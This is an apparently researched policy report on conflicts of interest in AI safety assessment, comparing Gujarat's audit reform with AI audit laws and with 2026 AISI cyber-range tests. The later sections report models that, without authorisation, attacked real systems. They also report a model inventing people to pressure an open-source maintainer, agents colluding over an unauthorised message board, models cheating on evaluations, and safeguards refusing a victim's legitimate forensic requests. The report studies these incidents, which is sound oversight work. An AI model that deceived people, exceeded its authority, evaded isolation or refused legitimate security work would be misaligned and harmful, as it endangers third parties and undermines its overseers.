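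### Where bias can enter

An assessor may be a tester who looks for dangers in a model or an auditor who checks whether a company follows a set of rules. Either can mislead readers without writing a false sentence.

This can happen when a developer leaves out a worrying subject, supplies an older version of the model or allows very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Such a short test may make a model look safer than it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

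Bias can also affect how assessors judge the results. Two experts can read the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it would help someone make a weapon. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, whether the experts' gain in accuracy was statistically significant depended on which correction the analyst applied. An assessor who hopes for another contract may settle such questions in the developer's favour without noticing.

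Finally, the published report may omit unwelcome findings. A rule that protects publication does not help with the other problems, because even a tester who is free to publish everything has no findings on a subject the developer excluded from the test.

### How plants in Gujarat got clean reports

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

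The scheme required audit teams to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, the regulator thought the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, and plants could shop around for a lenient auditor.

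Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost about 40,000.

To measure the false reporting, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors also reported 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

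The colleges did not find the same cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if the plants had really been controlling their emissions to stay just within the law, so the auditors must often have made up their figures. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. This error did not make their clients look better, and perhaps occurred because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a cleaner plant properly.

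Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 percent of readings within the limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 percent. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference of 29 percentage points as the rate of false reports.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

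In the reformed system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to pay for the work. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

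The rate of false reports fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to roughly 5, but the reform did not end them. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. The share of readings they reported as within the limits was 18 percentage points lower at the reformed plants than at the others, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones. When the researchers subtracted the re-check from each auditor's reading, the difference within firms pointed the same way, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.12).

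The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, so the true effect could be very small. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

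Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator penalized plants. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. If nobody has the power or the will to delay the release of an AI model, honest reports about it may have as little effect as they did on Gujarat's moderate polluters.

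### Why the four changes cannot be separated

The reformed plants got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the common pool, the re-checks and the pay for accuracy each contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given useful estimates.

Some combinations would also make little sense. Paying auditors from a common pool achieves little if plants still choose them, because an auditor who reports honestly will not be chosen again. Re-checks also achieve little in that case, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. A randomly assigned auditor can't measure a plant's pollution properly if the fee does not cover the laboratory bill. Without re-checks, auditors might keep any extra pay instead of spending it on measurement.

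Some evidence exists on individual parts of the reform, but it does not come from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus mattered, if nothing else changed then and the researchers modelled the earlier trend correctly. They also found evidence, which they call tentative, that firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently been through a re-check.

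A government that adopts only one of the changes therefore can't expect the 80 percent reduction. The old system provides more direct evidence that certification, limits on how long a firm could serve one plant and the threat of losing a certificate were not enough, because auditors invented readings while all three were in place.

The effect may also have depended on the setting. Before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A market with a few well-known assessors might start out more honest, because each has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument, but they believe that even in the highly concentrated US credit rating market, reporting was not reliably good without oversight. Their study lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have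 colluded with the auditors.

### Repeating an AI assessment

A government could copy the re-checks by hiring a second team to repeat an AI assessment, but a different result would be hard to interpret. In Gujarat, both sides used the same standard method at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks, and compared their readings with a legal limit. The comparison under the old system used 566 pairs of readings, so random differences largely cancelled out and the bias was easy to see.

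AI testers have no such standard method. Results depend on how well a team writes its prompts, so a second team may find more even if the first hid nothing. The developer may also have changed the model or its safeguards between the two tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which leaves room for honest disagreement about methods and how much risk is acceptable. Testing a model also gives only indirect evidence about what criminals will do with it, whereas a pollution reading measures the harmful substance itself.

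There are also far fewer AI assessments to sample. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor in Gujarat who invented ten readings had only an 11 percent chance of avoiding every re-check (0.8 to the power of 10). An AI assessor who did four assessments a year, with the same chance of a re-check on each, would have a 41 percent chance of avoiding them all that year. It would make more sense to repeat part of every assessment.

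Some parts are easy to repeat. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the tested version, a second team can run the same prompts on it. Other experts can mark the same answers without knowing the first marks, which would reveal bias in judging. They can also compare the full results with the published report to see what is missing. None of this would catch a bad choice of what to test, so the second team would also need time to explore on its own.

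A regulator could also test the assessors themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The regulator could have a developer weaken a copy of its model, for example by making it answer one class of dangerous question, and give that copy to the assessor. This resembles planting misuse in live traffic to test the monitoring staff. If the assessor missed the weakness, the regulator couldn't tell from the test whether the cause was bias, lack of skill or lack of time, but it would learn how far to trust a clean report from that assessor.

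### Developers' reports compared with outsiders'

The most direct evidence from AI concerns what companies publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A vague statement that the company checks for a problem earned 1, a result without much explanation earned 2, and a report detailed enough to interpret properly earned 3.

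Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The gap appeared in all seven subjects, but the way the researchers collected the sources probably widened it. They found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study that ignored privacy would not have turned up in the search for privacy, whereas a developer who ignored it scored 0.

Meta published detailed evaluations of bias for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental costs dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had published such information before, so it was possible to produce. The decline was uneven, though, and the average score for new releases rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

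Ten interviews with people from for-profit and non-profit developers suggest some of the motives. One interviewee said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies didn't want to look bad on the environment and so reported nothing. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or good methods. Outsiders can't always supply the missing information, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how it treats the people who label its data.

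All this is evidence of selective reporting, in which a company publishes some findings and leaves out others. It does not show biased results, in which a published figure differs from what a neutral tester would have found. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes only the 12 that went well, every figure may be correct and the overall impression still wrong. Reuel and colleagues recorded whether companies reported evaluations and in how much detail, but did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. They also excluded biological risks, so their scores do not show how well companies report on the most serious kinds of misuse.

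Another study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the policies in which 12 developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Seven of the 12 policies scored zero on the use of internal auditors. Those seven companies may have nobody whose job is to question a convenient result, but a policy document can't show that anyone has produced such a result.

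Proving that results are biased would require something like the Gujarat re-checks. Duflo and colleagues describe research by Strobl and Xia (2011) on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Researchers could make a similar comparison in AI by giving the same version of a model, with equal time and access, to a team the developer pays and a team it doesn't. Until someone does this for enough models, there is good reason to suspect that payment by developers biases AI assessments, but no measure of how much.

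### What outsiders have to gain

An assessor can refuse a company's money and still not be fully independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models and needs their permission to work with unreleased ones. As NPR reported, METR disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

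Companies can reward assessors with access. An assessor who publishes a harsh report may get less time with the next model, or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This pressure makes reports milder, as the hope of repeat business did in Gujarat.

Outsiders may also have reasons to exaggerate. A nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks may find it easier to raise money and attract attention after an alarming discovery than after months of finding nothing. People who already believe AI is dangerous are also more likely to choose this work. These suspicions are reasonable, but there is less evidence for this bias than for the pressure to be mild. Such organisations also publish reassuring conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there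 was fairly strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing very long-term goals of their own.

A shared outlook is a problem whatever that outlook is. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of the people in it have worked together or trained in the same places. Suppose three teams each have a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw. The chance that all three miss it is less than 3 percent if they work independently, but could be close to 30 percent if they share methods and assumptions. In that case, three clean reports would provide little more assurance than one.

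It would be hard to exclude everyone with ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Bringing in academics and specialists from other safety fields would reduce the overlap. Re-checks by a second team would also help, because they can expose exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones.

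### Rules in Illinois, California, the EU and Washington

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside assessment. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, but Illinois added a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

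Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer appoints and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

These conditions leave the main incentive from Gujarat in place, because an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the client. The Act's definitions also don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the phrase would exclude an auditor that earns consulting fees from the same developer, as Arthur Andersen did from the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

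The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes that framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak policy. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 policies they scored used vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, which would make it hard for an auditor to show that a company had broken those commitments.

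Much ordinary misuse also falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with biological weapons counts, as does a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A campaign like the one Anthropic found in 2025 might not count, because people approved the main steps.

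The Illinois auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe in general terms what kind of information it removed and why. The Act does not provide for a second auditor to repeat any of the work.

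California chose a voluntary system. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. The bill creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and the state will set requirements for their expertise and methods. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says it takes effect on 1 January. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day as SB 813, according to CIO Dive. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) analyzed an earlier version of AB 1405 and said the minimum standards would apply to audits carried out under any state law.

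A registry helps a developer or a member of the public find a qualified assessor. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, so California's approach will do more to keep assessors honest if the state investigates the work of those it lists and removes the ones who do it badly.

NPR reported that the EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code requires independent assessments in certain situations. This requirement therefore applies to companies that have chosen to sign.

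The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. If Congress did pass a law with equivalent audit and incident reporting requirements, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead.

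The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Status | Who appoints | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Introduced in 1996 | Plant | Plant | Nobody as a routine | Report goes to plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Experiment, 2009–2010 | Researchers, by random draw | Common pool | Engineering colleges, 20 percent of readings | Report goes to plant and regulator |
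| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer, regardless of result | No provision | Developer, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; SB 813 voluntary | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Binding only on signatories | Developer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Developer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

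All four AI arrangements appear to let the developer choose its assessor. Illinois does the most to get the findings published, but it requires an audit of a company's procedures, not a test of its models. A developer could therefore pass the audit every year while giving outside testers only four days with each new model.

### Paying assessors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute to a common fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that no company chooses or directly pays its own. They suggest a contribution of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between about $10 million and $50 million per company on the figures they used in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

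The fund would also set entry requirements for assessors, approve their methods and rotate those who worked with a single company for too long. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal includes two of the four changes made in Gujarat, outside appointment of auditors and payment from a common pool. It does not include random re-checks or pay for accuracy, and rotation alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

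Members could also put pressure on a fund that relies on voluntary contributions. Suppose two companies pay $50 million a year each and two pay $10 million each. If one of the large contributors left after a harsh report, the fund would lose 42 percent of its income, and its managers would know that when they chose the next assessor. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, and the regulator told the plants in writing that the new rules applied to them. A compulsory levy would give an AI fund similar protection.

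The fund would still need the companies' cooperation for access to their models. If a developer could refuse the fund's assessor or allow only a few days, it could limit what the assessor found without paying anyone. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a private fund cannot compel it. A law would therefore have to set the minimum time and which versions of the model assessors can test.

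A separate organisation would need to do the re-checks. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarises a proposal for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The proposal also calls for limits on assessors' financial dependence and for cooling-off periods. An auditor of auditors could repeat part of each assessment and bar assessors who did poor work. Its staff would need the same rare skills as the assessors, so it would have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations, at least at first.

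## Cyber tests by outside teams in 2026, their findings and accidents

A common fund for AI assessors is still a proposal, but governments already employ some testers whom no AI company appoints or pays. AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs such testers. In 2026 it repeatedly measured how well AI models can break into computer networks, and the models improved faster than it had forecast.

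These tests give warning of misuse, because a criminal could use a capable model to attack a victim. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing tried to deceive and attack real people over the internet. No user had told them to, so this was unauthorised action by the models, not misuse.

### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's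 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference from the earlier version at least this large about 37 percent of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress. It simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and no model had finished it before the new version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

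For early warning, the first three successes mattered more than the exact success rate, because an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. At a 30 percent success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66 percent of the time. On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders.

AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast models' cyber capabilities are growing, measured by the length of task they can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over a year, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the eight-month rate and about 5.9 times as long at the 4.7-month rate, so a defender who planned with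 the first estimate would have prepared for much weaker attackers.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated company has much stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

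The newest models always succeed on Zero Energy, so time and cost can still show whether their successors are better, but the success rate can't. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### What a simulation without defenders leaves out

The Last Ones had no security staff, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access. It could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

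Zero Energy was more like a real company because its computers ran automated protection software, but it had no people watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

The lack of internet access and human help may also have held the models back. According to Help Net Security's summary, AISI's report suggested that a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, as it usually does when testing what a model can do, so the test doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version.

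The lack of defenders matters most for slow attacks. If a security team had a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would go unnoticed about 1 percent of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an attack of that length would go unnoticed about 57 percent of the time. Both models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the faster one could be far more dangerous to a company with a good security team.

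The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on computer security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

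Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is fair evidence about how soon harm follows capability, but weaker evidence about the capability itself, because safeguards and monitoring may have stopped people from using it, and some successful attacks may not be publicly known.

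### Who gets the warning in time

AISI published the December result two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Companies that might be attacked with the model therefore had to rely on those safeguards for two weeks before they could learn of the result.

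They have more time to prepare for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expected open models to reach the level of Astra during 2027. AISI cautioned that it had not predicted from its measurements whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in capability, so the lead time could be longer.

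Haigh advised organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, disconnect systems they can't maintain, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He admitted the advice was not new. His warning works only if thousands of organisations do maintenance that many have put off for years, whereas a developer warned about its own model can delay the release.

### Government testers and private contractors

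AISI is part of a government department, so it does not lose customers over a harsh report. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other laboratories, would lose business if those laboratories stopped asking it for tests.

Auditors in Gujarat reported too favourably on the industrial plants that chose and paid them, but Irregular's published results on Astra were not obviously mild. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy tasks in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This agrees with AISI's finding that Astra was a large advance. But the result is a weak test of whether Irregular is biased towards the developer, because a developer may be glad to hear that its model is capable. A finding that the model's safeguards are poor would be a better test.

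The government tester may also know more about real attackers. The NCSC, which helped review Zero Energy's security design, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Through the NCSC, AISI could draw on classified knowledge that private companies normally lack. AISI still needed private expertise, and built the range with the American security company SpecterOps.

AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it can test a model before release, or without its safeguards, only if the developer agrees. The December tests covered only OpenAI's models, though AISI expected to test other companies' models later. A government also has its own reasons to want good news about AI. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked AISI's work to realising AI's benefits for growth. None of this shows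 that AISI has softened a finding, but the lack of company funding doesn't make it independent in every respect.

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also works with developers. In late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, the two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. The US government can use assessments like this to see how far behind foreign competitors are, but not to decide whether an American model is safe to release.

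### Tests that reached real targets

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cyber evaluations. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet. Three months or more passed between the earliest test and the disclosure, during which other evaluators could have checked their own environments for the same fault.

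Irregular had a similar accident with OpenAI's models. It notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but another misconfiguration gave them access. The invented target of one exercise had the same name as a real website. A model broke into that site and used login details it found there, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, although its audit was unfinished. It also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment.

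AISI's accident was different because AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges. In 10 of the attempts, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

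In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer became suspicious and refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it.

Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These rates can't be used to predict how either model would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the same model might have produced far fewer incidents if that agent had behaved differently.

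AISI found several causes. It had not told the models how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. But models sometimes broke the rules even when the instructions were correct. AISI also couldn't tell when, or to what extent, the models had identified their targets as real.

AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by doing something forbidden or outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk as models improved.

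### The in-house test that reached Hugging Face

Like some outside testers, OpenAI lost control of one of its own cyber tests. Between 11 and 13 July, agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves, over many steps) in the test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

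Safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack it had suffered. Axios reported that the models refused some of its requests for help with the analysis, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Misuse monitoring also hinders the work of genuine security firms.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

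An outside investigation like this is useful because the company has an interest in how the public understands the incident. It came six weeks after the attack, too late to be an early warning, but other developers could use its findings to check whether agents in their own tests were communicating. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its accident, so that AISI would not be the only judge of its own mistakes.

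The dates show how differently these incidents came to light.

| Test | When models acted | When someone noticed | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, which reached Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Victim by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July, by the victim |
| Tests of Anthropic's models that reached three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
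| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | Unclear | By 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August |
| AISI's tests of several models | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI was the quickest to notice its incident, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came from its general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part until 3 August, six days later. If OpenAI had been running similar tests of the same model that week, it would have had no reason to stop them.

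### Who answers for a test that goes wrong

In each of the outside tests, the evaluator built the environment, but the developer supplied the model and agreed to reduce its safeguards. The people who could be harmed had not agreed to any of this. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it and its outside testers agree on a test's scope, decide on internet access, handle login details, monitor the models and notify each other of incidents. These are basic terms, and if OpenAI has to review them after an accident, it probably had not settled them well enough before.

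The control team in a European bank's test can stop it at any time. An AI evaluation needs someone with the same power, but that person has to watch the models continuously and know which targets are real. The weekly reports used in bank tests would be too slow, since AISI's incident lasted only about three days.

AISI has since begun to add monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These changes make tests safer but can also make them less realistic. For example, Zero Energy ran without internet access, so the models could not download tools that a real attacker would have.

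### Accidents as material for new tests

AISI also drew on earlier incidents to design a new evaluation, which measured how often models attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test. The targets imitated open-source projects that many companies rely on, and the developers the models dealt with were also simulated. In results AISI reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. The classifiers meant to block this behaviour were off.

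Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had specified that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times.

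These results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour its test measured without fixing a related one. Anyone who saw only the in-house result could easily have concluded that Astra was the safer model, which is a good reason to have outsiders design some tests. AISI's test also has a weakness, since Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

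Results like these call for different protections from those against misuse. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to serious harm. Banning accounts can stop a malicious user, but not a model that goes beyond an honest user's instructions. For that, the developer has to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. Still, a model that can deceive software developers unprompted could probably do the same at a criminal's request, so a test for one problem can also warn of the other.

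### Testing time lost after the accidents

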